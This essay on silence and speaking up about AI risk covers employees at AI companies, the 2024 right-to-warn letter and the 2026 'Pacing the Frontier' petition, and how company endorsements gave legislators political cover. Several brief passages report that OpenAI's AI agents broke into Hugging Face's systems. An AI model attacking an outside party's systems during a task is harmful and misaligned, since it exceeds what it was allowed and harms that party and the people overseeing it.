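In 1974 the German pollster Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann proposed that opinions can disappear from public life in a spiral of silence. People fear isolation, so they watch which opinions are gaining support. Those who think their side is losing say less, which makes it look weaker and leads more of its supporters to fall quiet. She tested this by asking people whether they would join in if a stranger on a long train journey brought up a disputed subject. Unlike pluralistic ignorance, a spiral can start without anyone misjudging anyone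 else, because a minority that knows it is a minority may go quiet and end up looking smaller than it is.

Later researchers found a small effect. Carroll Glynn and colleagues pooled 17 studies in 1997 and found an average correlation of about 0.05 between believing that others agree and being willing to speak. In 2018 Jörg Matthes and colleagues put it at about 0.10, from 66 studies of more than 27,000 people. A correlation of 0.10 is roughly what one would see if 55% of people who thought others agreed with them spoke up, compared with 45% of people who thought others disagreed. The relationship was considerably stronger in conversations with family, friends and neighbours. It may be stronger at work too, since an employee has to go on seeing her colleagues, some of whom can block her promotion.

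Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken put more of the blame on managers in their theory of organizational silence, published in 2000. Managers who dislike criticism and believe they know best give their staff few ways to pass bad news upward. Employees compare experiences and conclude that speaking up is dangerous or pointless, often without having tried it. In 2003 Milliken, Morrison and Patricia Hewlin published interviews with 40 employees, 34 of whom remembered feeling unable at least once to raise an important problem with a boss. Their most common reason for staying silent was fear that others would think badly of them, for instance as troublemakers. About a quarter thought that speaking would change nothing, and slightly fewer feared punishment. The interviews show that one workplace silence can have several causes, though the sample is too small to show how common each is in general.

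Both theories need some care when applied to AI companies, because the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all signed the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI. An employee who says that AI could be catastrophic is agreeing with her boss, unlike one who says that her own company is being careless. Most of the evidence of pressure at AI companies concerns criticism of the employer.

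### OpenAI's exit terms and the "Right to Warn"

In May 2024 news broke that OpenAI had been pressing departing employees to sign away their right to criticise it. Anyone who refused could lose vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Bullock and Arnold (2025) of the Institute for Law & AI explain that the terms would have silenced former employees indefinitely, even about facts that were already public. OpenAI quickly apologised and promised not to enforce them.

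Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI that spring, had refused to sign. He risked about $2 million, 85% of his family's net worth, according to the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports insiders at AI companies. Someone who shared all his worries could reasonably have signed.

The terms applied only to people who were leaving, so they can't directly explain why anyone still at OpenAI kept quiet. Withdrawing them also left another financial motive for silence in place, because employees who own part of a company may not want to damage it in public, regardless of what they have signed.

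A few weeks later, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published an open letter calling for a "right to warn" about the risks of AI. The Hill quotes their complaint that confidentiality agreements prevented them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies that might be failing to address those concerns. The employees asked companies to promise not to retaliate against staff who voiced safety concerns. Engadget lists three further requests: an anonymous way to alert regulators and the public, a culture of open criticism, and an end to agreements that stop employees from speaking out.

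Six of the 13 signatories withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. This is fairly good evidence that some employees feared retaliation, though a group of 13 is too small to show how many others did. It is weaker evidence of pluralistic ignorance. The signatories asked for protection from their employers, and because they had already found one another, none of them seems to have needed reassurance that colleagues were worried too.

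### Whether employees have a safe way to report concerns

Whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report something illegal, but much of what worries AI employees is legal. *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees*, a policy brief, describes staff as relying on patchy state laws or trying to present their concerns as matters for the financial regulator. It also cites anonymous surveys in which employees said they feared retaliation. California has since adopted a law, in force from January 2026, that protects some employees of large AI developers who report catastrophic risks. It mainly covers people whose job is to assess or manage those risks, so an engineer on another team who notices a problem may have less protection.

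When AIWI began campaigning for companies to publish their internal whistleblowing policies, five of the six it assessed had not done so. AIWI rated only how open the companies were, so a company with a poor score might still handle complaints well. But an employee deciding whether to report something would probably want to know what happened to the last person who did, and few companies publish that.

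AIWI is also running an anonymous survey of staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. The questions cover what concerns people know of, what stops them from speaking up and how their companies evaluate concerns. Respondents needn't name their employer, and AIWI suggests that they use their own devices. In June 2026 AIWI was still promising a report. The results could help distinguish between the reasons for silence, though frightened or angry employees may be the most likely to answer. AIWI's list of topics doesn't include what employees think their colleagues believe, which the survey would need to cover to measure pluralistic ignorance.

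### What would get each kind of person to speak

The table shows how an employee who has kept quiet about AI risk might respond to two changes, depending on the reason for her silence.

| Why she keeps quiet | If she could speak anonymously | If she learned that her colleagues agreed |
|---|---|---|
| She fears retaliation | She would probably speak | She might speak as one of many |
| She thinks it would achieve nothing | She would still see no point | She might see more point |
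| She is loyal to her company | She would still not want to harm it | She might decide that speaking up would help it |
| She has money at stake | She would speak if her only fear was being identified, but not if she wanted to protect the value of her shares | She would still have money at stake |
| She isn't worried | She would have nothing to reveal | She might start to worry |

Employees often have several of these motives at once. Geoffrey Hinton's reason for waiting to speak out until he had left Google was closer to loyalty than to fear. Sumability's *AI Lab Workers Flag Safety Gaps as U.S. Policies Lag*, a brief summary of a report on laboratory workers, mentions employees who feared that speaking out would reduce their influence. Such an employee might keep quiet *because* she is worried about safety and hopes to do more good from inside.

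Money can also affect what people believe. An engineer whose savings are in her employer's shares may find reassuring arguments more convincing as a result. She would sincerely say in a confidential survey that she wasn't worried, and she would have no hidden worry that an alarm could give her permission to act on.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

Two years after 13 people called for a right to warn, more than a thousand employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The statement, published on 28 July, warned that companies might be close to automating AI research and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. The signatories wrote that competition kept any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for a coordinated slowdown,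 but did not yet call for the slowdown itself.

The GitHub user akrolsmir saved a copy of the list on the first day (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). It has 1,134 signatories, of whom 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

Metz and Ghaffary report in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt* that employees had circulated the petition among themselves before it came out. The thousand signatures were published together, so nobody had to stand alone in public. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* adds that two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise it. OpenAI's chief executive said his company had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's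 dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

In *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, a hostile investigation in a Stanford student newspaper, Wang (2026) alleges that effective altruists ran a premeditated campaign for a government-mandated slowdown. Any petition with a thousand signatures needs organisers, and good organisation doesn't make the signatories insincere. But it does mean the timing and wording reflect the organisers' plans as well as the employees' feelings.

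OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta declined to comment, while Google told Metz and Ghaffary only that it was committed to developing AI safely. Signing therefore took less courage than signing the 2024 letter, at least at Anthropic and OpenAI. Still, 267 of the first 1,134 signatories (24%) stayed anonymous, including some at Anthropic, whose chief executive had signed. They may not have known that he would. They may also have worried about strangers online, future employers or their visas, and an employer's endorsement would not fix those problems.

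### How many employees signed, and how many did not

Andrew Trask compared the number of signatures on the first evening with the number of people who listed each company as their employer on LinkedIn. The blogger thezvi quotes his figures in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

| Company | Share who signed | Signatories | Employees on LinkedIn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,567 |
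| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,473 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,219 |

The figure for Google DeepMind is too high, because the 199 include people from other parts of Google, such as its cloud business. LinkedIn's totals also cover recruiters, salespeople and others whom the organisers may never have approached. As thezvi points out, far more than 4% of the best-known people signed. The table also suggests that pressure to follow the boss was modest, since about nine in ten Anthropic employees didn't sign a statement their chief executive had signed.

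OpenAI's staff have shown they can speak almost unanimously when they want to. In November 2023, after the board dismissed Sam Altman, more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless he returned. Fear of retaliation evidently didn't stop them from defying the people formally in charge. They also had money at stake, because the crisis threatened a planned sale of employees' shares. One reader of thezvi's post recalled the letter as an example of what works, because it put pressure on the signatories' own bosses, and doubted that a petition to Washington would achieve much. An employee who agreed with him could share the worry behind such a petition and still not bother to sign it.

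If the first thousand names had given hidden sympathisers permission to speak, many more should have joined once the list was public. The total rose to 1,224 by the next day, and the software developer Simon Willison gives 1,324 a few days later, 17% more than on the first day's list. In September, Fortune (2026) still put it at more than 1,300. There was no rush, even though the new signatories could see that senior colleagues had signed and that two of the companies approved. But the organisers had probably already reached most of the likely supporters, and each extra name mattered less after the press had reported the letter. People may also have left signing to the thousand who had already done it, like Lena with her 30 colleagues.

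### Old worry, new worry and a new thing to sign

The statement appeared a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into another company's systems. The breach may have newly alarmed the signers, or the statement may have revealed worries they had held for years.

The concern appears to be older than OpenAI's disclosure. According to Fortune, the typical machine learning researcher in AI Impacts' 2022 survey put the chance of extinction or something similarly severe at 5%, or 10% when asked specifically about losing control of AI. Anthropic had called in June for a way to slow or temporarily pause AI development, so the statement's main request also came before the disclosure. Several signatories worked on AI safety for a living, so they can hardly have been hiding their worry.

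Only one of the 70 comments signatories had published by the end of the first day named the breach, and its author worked at Meta. OpenAI's employees may have preferred not to bring it up. Far more comments were about the speed of progress. A Google engineer who had evaluated AI systems for three years called the recent pace a shock. Max Kaufmann of Anthropic wrote that things were going much faster than he had expected even a year earlier, and that he was quite scared. His colleague Alex Cloud had written his own code a year before and now left it to Claude, Anthropic's AI model. These people had changed their estimate of the danger, as the evidence account predicts, but they seem to have done so gradually, through their own work. David Krueger, a researcher who founded the nonprofit Evitable, similarly guessed that many signatories felt a general unease with many causes (Nolan 2026, *More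 than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

None of the 70 wrote that they had been surprised to find their colleagues worried. That isn't decisive, because they presumably wrote their comments when they signed, before they could study the full list. But one anonymous Anthropic employee described a debate inside the companies about whether AI would advance itself beyond human control in two years or in four, and people having that debate don't need a petition to learn that their colleagues are worried.

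Some signatories did want to create common knowledge, though for a different reason than the one Yudkowsky's essay gives. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed to help establish common knowledge that companies might need ways to coordinate. Jeff Klingner of Google thought coordination would become possible once people in China, the United States and the different laboratories saw that the others also wanted to slow down. David Clyde of OpenAI, who was afraid of every path without a negotiated slowdown, valued the show of broad agreement. All three were thinking about how to act together, as Maya and Tom were, and none mentioned embarrassment. The statement's request for new tools also implies that shared worry would not be enough while each company could gain by racing ahead.

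An earlier letter about military uses of AI, by Google and OpenAI staff, had a similar purpose. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits* quotes their claim that the government was trying to divide the companies, and that this would work only "if none of us know where the others stand". They feared each company would give in because it expected its rivals to.

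The mild wording probably brought in people who would have refused a stronger statement. An OpenAI employee who posts as viemccoy called it the first letter of its kind that he found reasonable, and added that he didn't favour stopping. He had needed a different request, not permission to sign. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that they didn't want a pause. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic wrote that he did not yet consider the pace dangerous. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that slowing AI down could do more harm than good, but signed because a planned attempt would be better than a panicked one. The number of signatories therefore doesn't measure how many people are afraid.

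Vague wording also limits what a statement can make common knowledge. Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, complained that signatories could take "emerging risks" to mean the end of humanity while the public took it to mean the occasional security breach. thezvi agreed that the ambiguity was deliberate and defended it as necessary to get so many names. If Soares is right, two signatories who both fear extinction can't learn that about each other from the list. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, signed by name, but none of the first 70 comments is his. In September he resigned, warning that AI could kill everyone.

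### Quiet without a taboo

Most employees who didn't sign may have had no strong opinion. Someone who maintains a payment system or recruits engineers can work at an AI company for years without forming a view on whether AI will automate AI research. People who think the work is dangerous are less likely to join an AI company and more likely to leave one. And many employees who have thought about it may be optimistic.

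We can infer little from the number of signatures on a petition about how many employees are worried or afraid to speak. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, none of them afraid to speak. Thirty are very worried, 300 mildly like the idea of being able to slow down, and 670 have no opinion. If 20 of the very worried and 20 of the mild supporters sign, the petition gets 4% of the staff, about the same as the three companies together. It would also get 4% if 500 employees were very worried and fear kept 460 of them from signing.

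The organisers could learn which company is closer to the truth by confidentially asking a random sample of non-signatories whether they had seen the petition and why they hadn't signed. If most had never heard of it or didn't much care, there would be no taboo to explain. If many agreed with it but guessed that hardly anyone else on their team did, Yudkowsky's argument would fit them well.

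## Case evidence: political cover for officials acting on AI risk

The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" appealed to officials in Washington, who could also lose their jobs. A legislator who privately thinks AI is dangerous may say nothing until she has political cover, meaning support from others that makes taking a position less risky. Scientists, AI companies, party leaders and voters can provide it.

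### Permission structures

Political consultants call an arrangement that provides such cover a permission structure. Talking Points Memo's *Obama's 'Permission Structure' And His Last, Best Chance* traces the idea to David Axelrod, who worked on Michael White's campaign for mayor of Cleveland and later advised President Barack Obama. Axelrod felt that some white voters needed a permission structure before they would consider a black candidate. The city's daily newspaper provided one by endorsing White, who won 81% of the vote in white wards. White's personal story also helped him, so the figure doesn't show how much of his support came from the endorsement.

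Obama used the phrase "permission structure" in 2013, when he said that some Republicans in Congress knew a budget compromise was right but feared their own voters. His spokesman said the phrase was common at the White House, according to National Review. Obama's aides wanted senators to negotiate without him, because his support could make a deal harder for Republicans to accept. Pat Toomey, a Republican senator, said some colleagues hadn't wanted to be seen helping the president on a gun bill, just because he wanted it. A Democratic aide thought a permission structure for the budget would also have to let Republicans hide that they had given in.

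Political cover can therefore work differently from a fire alarm. The alarm Yudkowsky describes makes it obvious to everyone that leaving is acceptable, but these Republicans would have been safest if their voters hadn't noticed the compromise.

*"Juice" Meets the "Permission Structure"* (2013), a post on the political science blog The Monkey Cage, argued that Obama was too quick to assume legislators would vote his way if they were free of pressure from their constituents. On this view, changing their permission structure meant defeating many of them at the next election.

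The earlier rule for leaving a room can represent an official's position if she has several audiences, each able to punish her. She acts if the good she expects to do is greater than

*c* + *s*₁(1 − *q*₁) + *s*₂(1 − *q*₂) + *s*₃(1 − *q*₃)

Each *s* is what she loses if one audience disapproves, and each *q* is the chance that that audience approves. The table uses invented values, with *c* set to 5.

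| Audience | Loss if it disapproves | Chance of approval at first | Chance of approval later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her party's leader | 40 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Her voters | 30 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| AI companies | 20 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

Support from one audience can reduce the political harm an official faces for acting, but not by enough for her to act. Suppose acting would do her 72 units of political harm and she expects it to do 30 units of good. The harm falls to 58 if the companies come to support action, and to 46 if her voters do too, but she still keeps quiet. She acts only when her party's leader also supports it, which lowers the harm to 22.

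### Whether officials respond to what others think

Some of the best evidence on legislators' votes comes from New Mexico, where the political scientists Daniel Butler and David Nickerson surveyed voters in 2008 about a proposal for spending the state's surplus. They sent a randomly chosen half of the state's House members the results for their own districts, and those members were much more likely than the rest to vote as their constituents wanted. Each member got the results privately, so the experiment didn't depend on common knowledge. But it shows only that legislators follow their voters, not that voters' support frees legislators to follow their own convictions, as the idea of political cover requires.

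*Correcting misperceptions of out-partisans decreases American legislators' support for undemocratic practices* (2023) describes an experiment with 534 state legislators, who vastly overestimated how much the other party's voters supported undemocratic practices. Legislators who saw accurate figures became less supportive of such practices themselves. The researchers measured what legislators said in a survey, not how they voted.

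In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff tested messages about AI by emailing about 7,300 state legislators. Some emails told a story, such as one about a man whom police arrested because of a facial recognition error, and others gave expert information. Legislators who were sent a story were 30% more likely to click on a link or sign up for a webinar than those who were sent only basic facts about the sender, and expert information did about equally well. The expert emails might have done better than the stories if legislators had been waiting for experts to make the subject respectable, although legislators don't need political cover to open an email. Legislators from states with no AI laws were also more likely to respond, which suggests that some of them wanted to learn about AI.

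### July to December 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems. On 23 July a Democrat and a Republican introduced a House bill that would require AI developers to be able to shut their systems down, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Another bipartisan pair announced a bill on AI agents on 9 September and cited the incident as a reason.

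On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for AI companies to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons for his change of mind: the Hugging Face incident, and drastically faster AI progress since about that summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments seek a global agreement. Anthropic committed to letting evaluators in without waiting for its rivals.

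Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI all expressed support. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Altman also promised to let independent evaluators into OpenAI. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary.

President Donald Trump rejected the idea within two days. *Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026) quotes him blaming "negative forces" for warning of things that wouldn't happen. On 14 September he called the claim that AI would destroy the world a hoax. Yet on 29 September he and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that includes internal controls and outside auditors. That day House Speaker Mike Johnson promised "steady hands" but no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues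 back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

In November the Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Voters also passed more than 40 local measures to restrict data centres. At the end of the month, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) set out principles for legislation, including speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

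| 2026 | New evidence of danger | New knowledge of others' views | Interest or bargaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| July: the Hugging Face disclosure | AI agents had attacked a real company | Little | Legislators could use the news to promote their bills |
| 12 September: Amodei's essay and the replies | His report that progress had sped up | Leaders of four rival companies favoured slowing down | Leading companies might keep their lead |
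| 13–14 September: Trump's rejection | None | Republicans learned that their president was opposed | Competition with China |
| 29 September: the accord | None | Trump and six companies accepted some oversight in principle | A voluntary deal made a law look less urgent |
| November: the elections | None | Many voters cared about AI or data centres | Control of Congress changed hands |

The essay is the hardest of these to classify. The Hugging Face incident was already public, and legislators couldn't easily check whether AI was really helping to build its successors so quickly, but they could see for themselves that fierce competitors agreed. That agreement seems to have given them permission to act, and it was also evidence of danger, because those competitors know more about AI than almost anyone else. In the terms of the earlier rule, *p* and *q* may have risen together.

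The exit poll is ambiguous too, since some voters may have had only their electricity bills in mind.

### What officials said had moved them

Mike Rogers, a Trump ally who was running for the Senate in Michigan, came closest to saying that a statement had led him to act. He said Amodei's warning had convinced him that development must slow down so that government could catch up. If he meant this literally, the warning changed Rogers's estimate of the danger, as the evidence account predicts. Michigan was also a swing state, where a cautious position on AI might win votes.

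Several Democrats used the companies' words to justify action. Josh Shapiro, the governor of Pennsylvania, compared them to a flashing red light signaling that the president and Congress should act, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Washington scrambles to meet calls for AI guardrails*, a repost of a CNBC report. Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, called for action consistent with what leading voices in AI were saying, according to WVIA's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026). We would expect such statements from politicians using company leaders as cover. But neither man said he had been holding back until then, and politicians also quote experts to support positions they would have taken anyway.

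*Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (Associated Press, 2026) reports comments from three senators. John Thune, the Republican leader, said that on the night after the essay came out he spoke to the Democrat Amy Klobuchar about a path forward for a bill they were already working on. The essay may have made him hurry, but it can't have given him the idea. John Kennedy, a Republican, planned to offer a measure requiring a "kill switch" and said AI had become an issue particularly in the last few days. Mark Warner, a Democrat, said that Congress never does anything until it has a "holy heck moment". Kennedy and Warner were talking about attention, which a public event can attract even if no one had been hiding a worry.

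By December 2025 more than 100 British parliamentarians had backed a statement from ControlAI, a nonprofit, that called for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. The statement warned that superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, would compromise national and global security. It opened by citing the Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads who had called for action on the risk of extinction, so its organisers evidently thought that legislators would value being associated with them. The list of signatories could then reassure the next politician ControlAI approached, although supporting a statement is much easier than voting against one's party.

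### Acting without cover, and not acting with it

Between 2019 and 2022, before company leaders were asking for a slowdown, state legislatures introduced nearly 150 AI-related bills. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, surveyed 129 state legislators and studied laws passed in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. They found that the two parties cooperated partly because neither was yet identified with the issue and because legislators deferred to nonpartisan experts. Agreement became harder as lobbyists organised and each side tied AI to older disputes.

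This suggests that academics gave the early legislators a kind of cover, and that cover can weaken as an issue becomes partisan. But the researchers chose laws that had passed, so they can't show how often expert support failed to help. Early bills also tended to deal with particular uses of AI, such as setting insurance prices, which legislators could worry about without risking looking foolish.

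Bernie Sanders, an independent senator, is a better example of someone who acted without waiting. On 3 September, nine days before Amodei's essay, he and Representative Greg Casar announced plans to ban superintelligence. Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill when it was unveiled on 23 September. In *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, Cappelletti (2026) quotes one of them, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who thought an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the current path. The endorsements came after the announcement, so they can't explain why Sanders acted, though they might have made it easier for others to join him. The bill was still unlikely to pass.

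Many officials with plenty of political cover did nothing. Rahm Emanuel, Obama's former chief of staff, said Washington faced little resistance to regulating AI, because the AI industry was the first that had ever asked him for regulation. But Johnson said AI companies could slow down voluntarily, and that a moratorium would cost the United States its lead over China. Officials who believe this have a reason to oppose a law even if supporting one is socially safe.

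Other officials may have wanted a law but doubted they could get one. Rick Scott, a Republican senator, asked why anyone expected Congress to deal with AI when it couldn't pass a budget. Don Beyer, a Democrat who helps lead the Congressional AI Caucus, thought there was enough support to pass several bills and blamed the leadership for the delay. If he was right, legislators didn't need permission to act, but they did need the leadership to hold a vote. Democrats also seemed willing to wait until January, when they expected to control at least one house of Congress.

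By December, Sanders could cite much more support than he had in September. In a Senate speech on 2 December he told colleagues to listen to experts rather than take his word for it, and he quoted the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio as well as Amodei and Musk. According to Hindustan Times' *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national emergency'*, he also said that 46 of 47 communities had voted to restrict or suspend the building of data centres. He offered new evidence too, quoting the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, as saying that there were more AI-assisted cyber attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. If more senators join him in 2027, the reason could be the expert warnings, the local votes or the new evidence.

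### Why one autumn can't settle the question

The events of 2026 came too close together to separate their effects. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, a group of House Democrats wrote to Johnson on 11 September demanding that the House stay in session to pass safeguards, and Amodei published his essay the next day. An election was less than two months away. A legislator who spoke up on 14 September could have been responding to any of these.

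The timing of bills is also weak evidence. Staff may spend months drafting a bill, so one that appears after an incident may have been nearly ready before it. No one asked officials Prentice and Miller's two questions before and after each event, so we can't tell a senator who had just become worried from one who had been worried for years.

It is also impossible to observe how Congress would have acted if it had learned of the Hugging Face incident but never seen the essay. State legislatures might allow a closer comparison in future, if some receive a public endorsement from a local employer or party leader and similar ones don't.

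### Whether companies' support gives cover for weak rules

An endorsement provides the most cover when people believe it goes against the endorser's interests. Emanuel and Trump both found it odd that an industry was asking for regulation. Emanuel thought Congress should accept the offer, while Trump called it a conspiracy. Vice President JD Vance said the requests came across as "a bit of a Trojan horse" (TechRadar, *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance*).

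Some critics on the left were suspicious too. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI* (Wimbish and Dayen, 2026) suggested that Anthropic and OpenAI might want a slowdown because they were spending so much money. Amodei could be sincere even if his proposal would help his company, but a legislator who relies on his support has to defend herself against voters who think he is insincere.

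Companies' support can also steer legislators towards weaker rules than they would otherwise have chosen. Suppose a senator puts the benefit of a strict law at 30 and of a mild one at 12. At first, supporting the strict law would do her political harm of 40 and supporting the mild one 15, so she supports neither. Then AI companies call for regulation and endorse the mild law, which reduces the political harm to 25 for the strict law and 3 for the mild one. Both laws now have a net benefit, but it is 9 for the mild law and only 5 for the strict one, so she supports the mild one. If the mild law hadn't been available, she would have voted for the strict one.

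The accord could have had a similar effect by making it easier not to pass a law. A legislator could point out that the companies had already accepted outside auditors, even though nobody could enforce the agreement.

The companies' commitments were also vague enough to support very different policies. In September, none of those backing Amodei's plan had publicly named a model that the plan would delay. By December, thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complained that companies were withholding some of the access they had promised evaluators in order to protect their intellectual property. He also doubted that the audits Amodei wanted Congress to require would have any enforcement power.

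But Amodei asked for more than mild rules. In his November essay, he argued that a federal law should set a minimum, that states should mostly be free to go further, and that complying with the law shouldn't protect companies from being sued. These would be strange positions for a company that wanted only the appearance of regulation. They still fall well short of what Sanders wants. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* notes that OpenAI has described raising limits on AI's intelligence as safety improves, while Sanders would ban superintelligence permanently. A senator who votes for a permanent ban can quote the companies' warnings, but the companies will lobby against the bill.
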